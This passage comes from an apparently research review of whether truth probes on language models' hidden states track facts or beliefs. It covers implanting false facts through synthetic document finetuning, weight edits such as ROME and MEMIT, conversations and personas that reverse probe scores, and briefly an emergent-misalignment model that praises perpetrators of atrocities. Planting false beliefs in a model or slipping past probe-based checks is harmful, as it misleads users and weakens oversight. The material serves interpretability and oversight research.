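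The rate was high for SDF and for prompting in most cases, but not for the most egregious facts. So in the models that held the false version, the probe tended to classify the correct claim as false, as a probe that tracks beliefs should. This result was weakest for the class of facts that includes the claims that cakes bake at 350 °F and that gravity follows an inverse square law. Better examples of the result are the claims that Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment and that the golfer Dustin Johnson joined the LIV tour.

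A general shift in the hidden states can't easily explain the swaps, because raising or lowering all the scores together wouldn't reverse the order of the fact and the falsehood.

The question format might also explain why the probe agreed with the model's answers. Each test statement ended in a single letter, A or B, and the hidden state at that token may mainly represent whether the model would have chosen that letter, rather than whether it judges the claim true. The team also used the same 40 questions to test the model's behaviour, so the probe may have matched the model's answers simply by tracking its choice of letter. If so, the probe would still be a poor guide to the facts, but the result would be weaker evidence about how a probe scores a plain sentence.

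The prompted models give some support to this explanation. They often abandoned the false facts under pressure, yet the probe classified those facts as true almost as often as it did after SDF. When the team added the system prompt warning of false finetuning, the share of false facts that the probe classified as true fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models. The standard probe seems to follow what the model currently treats as true, and a challenge is needed to show whether a claim comes from the weights or from the prompt.

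### Events the unedited model could not know about

A probe might score correct claims about events after the model's training cutoff as false even before anyone edits the model. For their post-cutoff facts, Slocum and colleagues started from newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad government, and these events tended to be surprising. The invented version, in which the event didn't happen, was therefore more plausible to a model trained on earlier text.

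The unedited model's answers show this effect clearly. In tasks and estimates that depended on these events, its answers often fitted the invented version better than the real one. But the model had no firm view. When asked about the events directly, it declined to answer about half the time because they came after its cutoff, and the team calculated its scores only from the answers it gave. An expectation like this does not count as a stored belief under the definition used here.

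The team explains this effect in the model's answers, not in its probe scores. A probe that follows the model's expectations should also score surprising true events low and plausible inventions high. In one case, a probe on an unedited Llama-3 8B scored the invented claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 at 0.85.

Only one result directly suggests that the probe scores correct claims as false in the unedited Llama 3.3 70B, and it is hard to interpret. When the team replaced the multiple-choice questions with ordinary chat answers, the probe often swapped true and false, even though this model had no implanted facts. The team suspects that the probe, which was trained on choices between two categories, generalized poorly to chat answers. If so, these errors are not evidence about the model's beliefs. Whatever the cause, anyone using the probe to check those answers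 would have seen it reject correct claims.

### Adversarial probes

Standard probes are trained on statements where the model's beliefs match the facts. Slocum and colleagues also trained what they call adversarial probes on statements where the two conflict, to test whether any direction in the hidden states still separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

The researchers used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, because they had to implant many facts at once. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and added 20 topics on which the model had received no extra training. They then trained a linear probe on layer 15 to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They labeled statements by whether they were actually true, even where the model had learned the opposite.

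A simplified calculation shows why such a probe need not follow beliefs. Suppose again that one component of the hidden state is +1 for statements the model believes and −1 for those it rejects, and that every topic has equally many true and false statements. If the held-out topic is an implanted falsehood, belief and fact agree on 40 training topics and conflict on 19. The belief component then averages (40 − 19)/59 ≈ 0.36 over the true statements and −0.36 over the false ones. The difference of means is about 0.71, compared with 2 if there were no conflicts.

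Suppose a second component is +f for true statements and −f for false ones on every topic, whatever the model believes. Its difference of means is 2f. On the held-out implanted falsehood, the belief component adds 0.71 to w·h and the second component subtracts 2f². The probe rejects the falsehood if 2f² is greater than 0.71, so f must exceed about 0.6. Logistic regression could reject it with a smaller f, because it can give the belief component zero weight. A probe of this kind can therefore reject a falsehood that the model believes, provided the hidden states contain some other feature that distinguishes it from true statements.

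The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, although their training data contained nothing on the same topics. The probes failed on the most plausible falsehoods, which were all the post-cutoff ones and three of the five from before the cutoff. No single direction learned from the other topics could distinguish these from true statements.

It is less clear how the probe detected the other falsehoods. The hidden states might retain traces of the original facts, or they might reflect a conflict between the claim and other things the model knows. They might also contain traces of the synthetic training, which is why the team included 20 true implanted facts. A probe that rejected everything learned from synthetic documents would get those wrong. When the team left the true implanted facts out of the probe's training set, the probe got better at detecting the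 pre-cutoff falsehoods, so synthetic training does leave traces that a probe can use. Even then, all the post-cutoff falsehoods and two from before the cutoff went mostly undetected.

To find out which signs an adversarial probe relied on, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They examined the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe. Some were features a truth probe should use, such as one active on false geographical claims like "the capital of Canada is Toronto". Another was active on impossible scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light. Two features active on words for normal or cautious choices pointed toward "true".

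This last pair suggests a rather trivial explanation for part of the probe's success. The synthetic documents use words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and they often present the implanted fact as unexpected but true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe exploited this quirk, and they warn that the model may still believe a claim that a probe can distinguish from genuine knowledge. In a summary for a wider audience, they draw a stronger conclusion, writing that an accurate probe suggests the model's representations "know" which implanted claims are false, even if its behaviour doesn't show it. The more cautious reading fits the autoencoder results better.

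These results are only a little encouraging for using probes to check claims. An adversarial probe can recover some facts that a model no longer believes, but it must be trained on claims that the model is known to get wrong. Errors from ordinary training also lack the wording peculiar to synthetic documents. The falsehoods that escaped detection were the plausible ones, which are probably the ones that someone checking claims most needs to catch.

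### Effects on unrelated truths

Training a model on a false fact can lower a probe's scores for unrelated true claims. A small experiment with Llama-3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters used SDF to implant three false facts, each in a separate copy of each model. The facts were wrong baking instructions, the invented dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on location. A difference-of-means probe at the middle layer, trained on Spanish vocabulary statements and their negations, then scored the implanted claims and 40 simple true and false statements on other subjects.

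The scores for the implanted claims rose in all six models. In the 8B model the baking claim went from 0.09 to 0.47 and the mathematics claim from 0.40 to 0.94. The dwarf planet claim had less room to rise and went from 0.85 to 0.94. The baking score rose a lot but stayed just below the usual boundary of 0.5, which fits the finding that SDF works less well for egregious facts.

At the same time, the probe separated the unrelated truths and falsehoods less well. In the unedited 8B model, its scores averaged 0.90 for the truths and 0.02 for the falsehoods, a gap of 0.88. The gap fell to 0.78 after training on the false facts about baking, 0.73 for the dwarf planet and 0.67 for mathematics. Almost all of the change came from the truths, whose average score fell to between 0.70 and 0.83. In the 3B model, the average for the truths barely changed, while the average for the falsehoods rose from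 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Training a new probe on each edited model did not remove the effect.

With only 40 statements and three false facts, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning falsehoods from that of training on an unfamiliar kind of text. Two of the control datasets support the idea that learning falsehoods damages a model's grasp of truth in general, since the gap was 0.88 after the 8B model trained on airline booking dialogues and 0.89 after it trained on helpful assistant conversations. But training on worked mathematics problems, which contain no deliberate falsehoods, reduced the gap to 0.75. Whichever explanation is right, a correct claim can lose some of its score without the model having learned anything that contradicts it.

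### One frozen probe, four versions of the world

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a probe that avoids two of the difficulties in the work on Llama 3.3 70B. They froze the probe before any training and applied it to plain statements instead of multiple-choice answers.

Kumar and colleagues studied what a model learns about the people who use AI assistants. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents each, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios. Each set described a different motive as the most common among users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply finishing the task. They then trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with three training runs per set.

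The copies' behaviour changed along with their stated beliefs. Models trained on the exploitative world attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. In a trust game, the models trained on the exploitative world had $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who might return a share. They sent an average of $0.08 when the partner was a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

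Kumar and colleagues fitted the probe's direction at layer 49 of the unmodified Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations and the negations of those statements. They then measured how far along this direction each world's claims fell in each trained model. In every model, claims from the world it was trained on fell further toward "true" than claims from the other three worlds.

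Repeating the measurement on negated versions of the claims gave the reverse pattern, so the direction was probably not just responding to familiar words.

Whether most users want to help others or just to finish a task is not a settled fact like the result of a vote, so these claims don't have clear true or false labels. The design still shows that the probe can't be tracking the facts in all four models, because the four worlds name different motives as the most common one and at most one of them can be right. If one is, the three models trained on the other worlds all place a false claim above the true one on the same frozen direction.

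The experiment doesn't measure how often the probe misclassifies claims. Kumar and colleagues report positions along the direction, averaged over several wordings of the claims, and a true claim could rank below a false one but still fall on the "true" side of the boundary. The results are better evidence of how a probe ranks rival claims than of whether it would classify a true claim as false when tested on that claim alone.

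### Repeated misinformation, measured without a truth probe

False claims are more likely to enter a model through further training on new text than through a deliberate edit. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, simulated this by training four Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on text that repeated plausible errors, such as giving gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79. The text covered 52 items in several styles, from social media posts to encyclopedia entries. The researchers varied the share of instances that gave the wrong answer.

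Although the title suggests a study of truth probes, belief here means the model's preference between two answers:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(wrong answer | question)

A negative value means that the model prefers the wrong answer. When 10% of the text was wrong, the models preferred the wrong answer on 5% to 9% of the questions. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the text was wrong, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was wrong. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models mostly switched answers instead of becoming undecided.

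An earlier version of *Layer of Truth* also examined whether "truth-sensitive activation directions" from a small model could steer a larger one. Steering tests whether the directions can change a model's output, so it doesn't show how a probe would score the correct and incorrect answers.

The results still bear on which layers to probe. Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts hidden states from earlier layers into next-token scores in the same way the model converts its final hidden state. When at least half of the text was wrong, the preference for the wrong answer appeared mainly in the late layers. When all of it was wrong, the right answer's score fell to an average of 7.3 below the wrong answer's at layer 36. A gap of that size corresponds to odds of roughly 1,500 to 1 (e^7.3) for the wrong answer over the right one.

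Replacing single hidden states in the retrained models with those of the clean model restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and again this worked best in the upper layers. A probe at a middle layer might therefore still score the correct claim as true. The logit lens can't show whether it would, because a middle layer may represent truth in a form that the model's final step doesn't translate into an answer.

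The two studies of implanted errors also seem to disagree about which facts are easiest to overwrite. Churina and colleagues found the largest changes in concrete, common facts, while Slocum and colleagues had the most trouble with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. This may be because some false claims conflict with more of a model's knowledge than others. Changing an atomic number affects little else that a model knows, but the claim that the Berlin Wall was faked contradicts much of what it has learned about the Cold War.

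### What implanted falsehoods leave untested

Together, the experiments with truth probes are strong evidence that probes do not track the facts independently of the model. The same kind of probe gives a correct claim a high score in one copy of a model and a low score in another, and the copies differ mainly in what they learned in training. The effect appears with both refitted and frozen probes, and with both multiple-choice answers and plain statements.

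The evidence is weaker for errors that a model picked up in its original training. An implanted error replaces a fact the model had already learned, and 40,000 documents on a single subject make that subject unusually prominent. Slocum and colleagues found that, in a version of SDF without the added web pages and markers, the implanted subject left traces in the model's hidden states even when it processed unrelated web text. An ordinary misconception, learned from a few scattered pages, would presumably leave much fainter traces, and a probe might treat it differently.

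Almost all of this work also changes beliefs from true to false. The adversarial probe experiment included 20 true facts, but to control for traces of synthetic training, not to correct errors. A more direct test would start with questions that a model consistently gets wrong and record a probe's scores for the correct answers. Researchers would then train the model on documents that take some of those answers for granted, leave the other errors uncorrected, and measure all the scores again. If the scores were low at first and rose only for the corrected claims, the model's mistaken beliefs would be the likely cause of the low scores.

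Research on knowledge editing has produced little data that could be used as is for such a test, because its common datasets contain many questions that the model already answers correctly before the edit. A useful dataset would have to focus on questions that each model consistently gets wrong.

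## Edits to selected weights, and whether the old fact survives

A localized edit changes only one or a few of a model's weight matrices. The edited model usually gives the new answer, but the old fact may survive in weights that the edit didn't change. If so, a truth probe could track the old fact, the new one or a mixture of both, depending on where in the model it reads.

### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

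ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and its successor MEMIT both change the feed-forward step of a layer. The last matrix in that step, W, turns an internal vector k (the key) into an output Wk (the value), which the layer adds to the token's hidden state. ROME starts from the idea, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), that any such matrix can be treated as a memory that maps keys to values. On this view, the key for "Marie Curie" retrieves the information about her stored in the matrix.

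Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, use the prompt "Marie Curie discovered", which a model completes with "radium", and an edit that changes the answer to "krypton". To make such an edit, ROME needs a layer, a key and a value. Researchers choose the layer by causal tracing, in which they corrupt the prompt and then restore single hidden states to find the ones that bring the answer back. The key k* comes from the last token of "Marie Curie". ROME averages it over several contexts so that, as *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains, the edit also works for other phrasings. The value v* is a vector that leads the model to output "krypton". ROME then adds a matrix Δ to W so that

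(W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

Δ has rank one, so there are fixed vectors a and b such that Δk = (b·k)a for every key k. If we scale b so that b·k* = 1, then a must be v* − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the old one. If another subject's key gives b·k = 0.02, the layer's output shifts by only 2% of a. The edit therefore barely changes the output for other subjects as long as b is nearly perpendicular to their keys.

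ROME edits one fact at a time. According to *COMPKE* (2025), MEMIT changes several layers in a single pass and can edit many facts at once. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

The equation constrains only one matrix's output for one key. Other layers may also help the model recall radium, and the method does not remove what they store.

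### Restoring the old answer with a mask

Holmov and colleagues tested whether an edit overwrites the old fact or only keeps it from reaching the output. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with an entry for each weight in an edited matrix. A one keeps the edited weight, and a zero sets it to zero. The training favored masks that made the model prefer the old answer again, removed few weights, and left its other predictions close to those of the unedited model. The mask doesn't simply undo the edit, because it never restores a weight to its value before the edit.

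A single mask had to work for all the training edits. For ROME, the team trained it on 3,000 edits covering ten kinds of relation and tested it on 1,700 edits of other facts. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing. The table gives the results on the test edits.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted from the edited matrix | Old answer more probable than new | Top answer same as before the edit |
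|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The old answers must have come from the remaining weights, because the mask was the same for every fact and wasn't trained on the test facts. This is strong evidence that most of these edits don't erase the old fact. On ten kinds of relation left out of its training, the ROME version of the mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. It's unclear whether the edits it didn't reverse had erased the old fact or the mask just didn't work on them.

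To see how the edits suppress the old answer, the team measured how much each attention and feed-forward step adds to an answer's score. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward step's contribution rose 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention steps then added much more to the new answer, and its average probability reached 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the old answer before the edit. In LLaMA-3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly larger than usual, and the attention steps' contribution jumped later, around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps but left the later feed-forward steps much as they were in the unedited model.

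Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits work by "overattention", in which later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal and the old fact doesn't reach the answer. Their measurements fit this account but don't establish it, because an attention step would also add more to the answer if it gave the subject its usual weight but copied a larger signal from it. When they kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on the masked weights but some succeed without them.

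The mask experiment shows that the weights still contain the old fact once part of the edit is disabled. But a truth probe on an edited model reads hidden states with the whole edit active, and the old fact could survive in the weights while being too faint in those states for the probe to detect.

### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can return to the old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text is added to it. They added a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before a prompt testing an edit to who the president is.

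Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after the summary, 62% after the repetition and 38% after the question. With MEMIT, the figures were 53%, 40% and 37%. These percentages overstate how fragile edits are in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, had already returned to the old answer.

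Xie and colleagues then traced where the reversal happens by copying hidden states from the run with the added text into the run without it. Copying the state at the subject's last token had an effect mainly in early layers, where it weakened the new answer. Copying the state at the prompt's last token had an effect mainly in late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one. They attribute this to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step. Switching off the most active of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model cut the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

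However, all three additions bring up the old answer, so these heads may partly be copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. Adding text about a third, equally plausible answer would help distinguish copying from retrieval. If the model then gave the third answer just as often, the reversals would be little evidence that the old fact survives.

Xie and colleagues also differ from Holmov and colleagues on how much of the old fact remains in early layers. Holmov and colleagues describe the feed-forward steps after the edited layer as still encoding it. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens on the subject's last token and found that the old answer consistently ranked below the new one, even when the added text had weakened the new answer. They conclude that very little of the old fact builds up at that position, and that later attention steps bring it in.

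The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Xie and colleagues looked for the old answer in the hidden state of one token, while the mask experiment tested whether the model's weights could still produce it. A fact can be missing from the subject's hidden state in early layers and still enter the computation later. The logit lens can also miss early-layer information that is not yet in the form of an answer. The two teams also used mostly different models.

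The old answer can return in the middle of a response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, give the example of a model edited with AlphaEdit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model first answered Rome, then contradicted itself and went back to Paris. The researchers tested five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with direct questions and with prompts that mentioned both answers. For AlphaEdit, nearly 30% of edits led to such a contradiction in at least one of the two tests.

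Li and colleagues also made unedited models begin their reply with the new fact. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then contradicted it 95.6% of the time. An unedited model still holds the old fact, so it should contradict a false statement at the start of its reply. Li and colleagues take the result as evidence that inserting isolated facts is bound to cause conflict, but it is more useful as a baseline for an edit that changes only the first words of an answer. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often, so their edits must have changed more than the first words.

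### Giving the new answer but choosing the old one

An edited model may also write the new answer when asked an open question but choose the old one when offered both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this surface compliance. They didn't test ROME or MEMIT, but they did test AlphaEdit, which belongs to the same family of methods. The other two editors they tested, RLEdit and UltraEdit, change different matrices, some in later layers.

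Their edits were meant to correct the model's wrong answers, which is unusual in this field. For example, when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert", and the edit inserted the correct answer, John Russell Hind. The team made 1,000 such edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked it the questions in both open and multiple-choice form.

| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer when offered both |
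|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit shows the largest gap. Its edited model wrote the new answer to most open questions, but in multiple choice it chose that answer only slightly more often than the unedited model did. On open questions, the new answer's log probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old one's, or odds of about 3,500 to 1 (e^8.17), so weak edits do not explain the gap. The appendix does not clearly specify which questions the multiple-choice percentages cover, so the comparison between editors is more reliable than the size of any one gap.

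If a stored belief means consistent answers to differently worded questions, many RLEdit edits don't give the model a new belief. A probe that scored the old answer as true in those cases could still be tracking the model's beliefs, even though the model writes the new answer. AlphaEdit did much better in this test, but choosing between two answers is a fairly easy test of belief, and Slocum and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply the new fact in other tasks.

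### Detecting an edit from the hidden states

Before researchers had worked out these mechanisms, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that hidden states can reveal whether an answer comes from an edit. The experiments used two very old models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and edited 1,000 facts for each combination of model, dataset and editing method. A classifier trained on only 126 examples used the hidden state at the last token of a prompt, just before the model would answer, to sort the facts into edited and unedited.

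The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing would score about 50 here.

| Method | Type | F1 from last-layer hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Changes a chosen layer directly | 86–97 |
| MEMIT | Changes several chosen layers directly | 65–80 |
| MEND | A second network predicts the weight changes | 53–60 |
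| MALMEN | A second network predicts the weight changes | 49–63 |

ROME's edits were easy to detect, MEMIT's were harder, and those of MEND and MALMEN were barely detectable. In layer-by-layer tests, detection of ROME and MEMIT edits rose above chance at the edited layers or shortly after them. *Has this Fact been Edited?* attributes the ease of detection to the models' unusually high confidence in the edited facts. This explanation fits the amplified signal that Holmov and colleagues later measured.

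This classifier detects edits rather than falsehoods, so it would flag a corrected error as readily as an implanted falsehood. But one of the two datasets, CounterFact, consists of false edits, so a probe trained on true and false statements from a model edited with that dataset could learn to detect the edits instead of the falsehoods. It would then seem to track the facts. Slocum and colleagues guarded against this mistake by including true implanted facts.

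### What a truth probe should read after an edit

A search found no experiments that run a truth probe on models edited with ROME or MEMIT, but the evidence on how the edits work supports some predictions.

An edit can't affect any hidden state before the first layer it changes, so a probe on an earlier layer scores every claim exactly as it did before. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT changed layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, so a probe at layer 12 would not detect the edit, even if the model consistently answered "krypton". According to *Has this Fact been Edited?*, MEND and MALMEN generally change the last few layers. A probe at a middle layer would then still score the old fact as true, and refitting it wouldn't help, because the hidden states it trains on would also be unchanged.

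After the edited layer, the new fact should be strongest at the last token of "Marie Curie", where ROME inserts it. But a truth probe normally reads the end of the claim, which the edited signal reaches mostly through attention in later layers.

| Method | Where the probe reads | Fact that should dominate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME or MEMIT | Any token, before the edited layers | Old, with unchanged scores |
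| ROME or MEMIT | End of the claim, soon after the edited layers | Old, or a mixture |
| ROME or MEMIT | End of the claim, in late layers | New |
| ROME or MEMIT, with text about the old answer before the claim | End of the claim, in late layers | Often the old one again |
| MEND or MALMEN | Any token, before the edited layers | Old, with unchanged scores |

The second row is the least certain. In LLaMA-3.2, MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, but the attention steps added most to the new answer in layers 17 to 22. A probe at layer 14 might therefore still score "Marie Curie discovered radium" as true, while one at layer 24 scored it as false. But the detection results show that some trace of an edit reaches the end of a prompt almost immediately. All these measurements come from unfinished prompts, where the model still has to supply the answer. A finished claim already contains the answer, and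 the model may compare it with the subject at an earlier layer.

Even an edit that removed radium completely might not simply swap the two scores, because ROME's edits work in one direction. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the contributions of a matching subject and attribute cancel. After the edit, "Marie Curie" would add krypton instead of radium, but "krypton" would still add its real discoverer, William Ramsay. The claim that Curie discovered krypton would therefore leave Ramsay and Curie uncancelled, and the claim that she discovered radium would leave krypton and radium uncancelled.

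Each claim leaves two pieces of size ½, so its vector has a squared length of 2 + 2 × ¼ = 2.5, halfway between that of a stored truth (2) and an ordinary falsehood (3). The probe reads a component of 1/√2.5, or about 0.63, just below the boundary of 0.65. It would classify both claims as false, with the same score, although the model's answer had switched completely.

Suppose the edit leaves radium in place and adds a krypton signal *a* times as large. The krypton claim then leaves a total of ¼(3 + (*a* − 1)²) and the radium claim leaves ¼*a*², so krypton scores higher only if *a* is greater than 2. With *a* = 3, the squared lengths are 3.75 for krypton and 4.25 for radium, and both claims look more false than an ordinary falsehood. These numbers are only an illustration, since large models don't seem to rely on this normalization effect, but they show why an experiment should report the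 scores of both claims and not just which one is higher.

An edit from radium to krypton would also be a poor test of whether probes track beliefs or facts. If the probe still scored the radium claim as true after the edit, it might be tracking either the facts or an old belief that the edit had only suppressed. Correcting an error avoids this problem. Suppose a model consistently names Aubert as the discoverer of 14 Irene, and an edit changes its answer to Hind, the correct one. A probe that tracks the facts should score the claim about Hind as true even before the edit. A probe that tracks a suppressed old belief should still favor Aubert afterwards, and one that tracks the new answer should switch to Hind. Gu and colleagues' questions could be a starting point for such a test.

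## Claims introduced by a prompt, retrieved text or an assigned role

Changing a prompt does not change a model's weights, so a probe that tracked only stored beliefs would give a claim the same score whatever text came before it. In practice the score changes, in some experiments so much that the probe classifies false claims as true and true ones as false. Text that argues for a claim seems to have a large effect, while asking the model to play a historical figure has a much smaller one.

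### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences

*Truth-value judgment in language models* measures how a probe's score for a claim changes with premises, which are sentences that come before the claim and bear on whether it is true. One of its datasets consists of school science questions. A prompt might contain a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by the premise "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", labeled as correct or incorrect, and then the answer "June". The researchers compared the probe's score for the answer across different versions of the prompt.

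In Llama 2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained on prompts without premises gave right answers an average score of 0.78 when the premises were labelled correct and 0.59 when the same premises were labelled incorrect. For wrong answers, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. Labelling the premises incorrect cut the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.54 to 0.18 but did not reverse it. The probe responded to the labels even though the premises are true and the model had probably learned many of them in training.

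To measure consistency, the researchers compared the effect of a relevant premise with that of text that should make no difference. They define the premise effect as

PE = (score of the claim after the premise) − (score of the claim alone).

Suppose a relevant premise raises a score from 0.50 to 0.70, and random letters raise it to 0.60. The error is then 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. For the probe above, the average error was 1.04 for random letters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so random letters typically moved the score about as far as a relevant premise did. These averages may be high partly because some claims barely responded to the relevant premise, which makes the denominator small, although the averages exclude extreme values. Training the probe on prompts that contained premises lowered the average errors to 0.52 and 0.58, respectively.

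When a prompt labels a premise incorrect, a model can accept the label, which removes the support for the claim, or rely on its own view of the premise and ignore the label. On the science questions, the probe scores mostly followed the labels. In OLMo-7B, they did so more strongly in the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions. The other dataset pairs a description of a picture the model can't see, such as children playing in water, with a second description that may or may not fit ("The children are wet"). When the second description followed from the premise, one probe gave it an average score of 0.90 if the prompt labeled the premise correct and 0.81 if the prompt labeled it incorrect. The model had no stored belief about the picture, so the probe was probably responding more to the overlap in content between the descriptions than to the label.

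The researchers also tested whether the model uses a premise's position along the truth direction when it evaluates the claim that follows. In Llama 2-13b, they shifted the hidden states at the end of each premise toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, without changing the text. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that the premises supported, and rose for claims that they contradicted. This suggests that the direction carries information from one sentence to the next, and it explains how a false premise can lower the score of a correct claim.

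*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how context changes the truth direction. Context generally increased the separation between true and false statements. In most cases, relevant context changed the direction and separation more than random context did. The paper compared relevant and random context only at the final layer, which may be why irrelevant text looks less disruptive in its results.

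### Conversations that reverse the scores

The science premises changed scores without reversing them on average, but a longer conversation can reverse them. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Their probe reads the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply. For each question, they subtract the wrong answer's score (before the sigmoid) from the right answer's, then add up the differences. A negative total means that the probe scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

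The total turned negative after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. As in the game that Jayabahu studied, the probe may have been tracking the answer the prompt called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts and used it in the rest of their experiments.

Even this probe reversed on some questions after the researchers replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe ranked wrong answers above right ones on questions about the conversation's subject, while its scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Testing a probe on unrelated, well-known facts therefore can't rule out this kind of failure.

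A conversation about the model's own consciousness had the same effect, whether the researchers replayed an existing script or had Gemma write its own replies. Nobody knows the right answers to some of the questions about consciousness, so the chakra conversation is better evidence on whether the probe tracks facts. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched each time Gemma changed parts. Since the weights never changed, the probe can't have been tracking only stored beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing.

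Clearly fictional text had much less effect. The scores barely changed after the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. Changes were also somewhat weaker in the smaller 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. The researchers tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how often an ordinary chat would reverse a probe.

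### Fifteen historical personas

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether role-playing alone can reverse a probe's scores. If it can, asking a model to play Charles Darwin should raise the probe's scores for false claims that Darwin believed. The study uses ten historical figures and five invented types, such as a Renaissance advisor. For each persona, the researchers generated 120 statements in each of several categories, based on whether the statements are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them.

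| True today? | Would the persona accept it? | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves (Darwin) |
| No | No | False claims on similar topics that people already rejected at the time |
| Yes | Yes | Facts already accepted at the time |
| Yes | No | Germ theory, for someone who lived before the 1850s |
| Yes | Unknown to the persona | Later discoveries, such as DNA for Darwin |

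They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and put the scores on a common scale:

scaled score = (s − F)/(T − F)

Here s is the raw score, F the average for false reference statements and T the average for true ones, so 0 is typical of a falsehood and 1 of a truth. A common scale is necessary because a persona prompt lowers all scores. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced w·h + b by an average of 2.38 for simple truths and 1.99 for obvious falsehoods. A drop of 2.38 would take a true claim from 1.5 to −0.88 and lower its score from 0.82 to 0.29. The usual boundary would then classify the claim as false, although nothing in the prompt contradicted it.

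The researchers also trained the model to play each persona. Persona finetuning trained it on 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly in many other areas. They used bad medical advice as the harmful data.

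The researchers tested the models' commitment to a claim by having them assert it, then telling them that many experts disagree. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Falsehoods scored by the probe | Rise in scaled score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
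|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | Those the persona believed | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Those the persona believed | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

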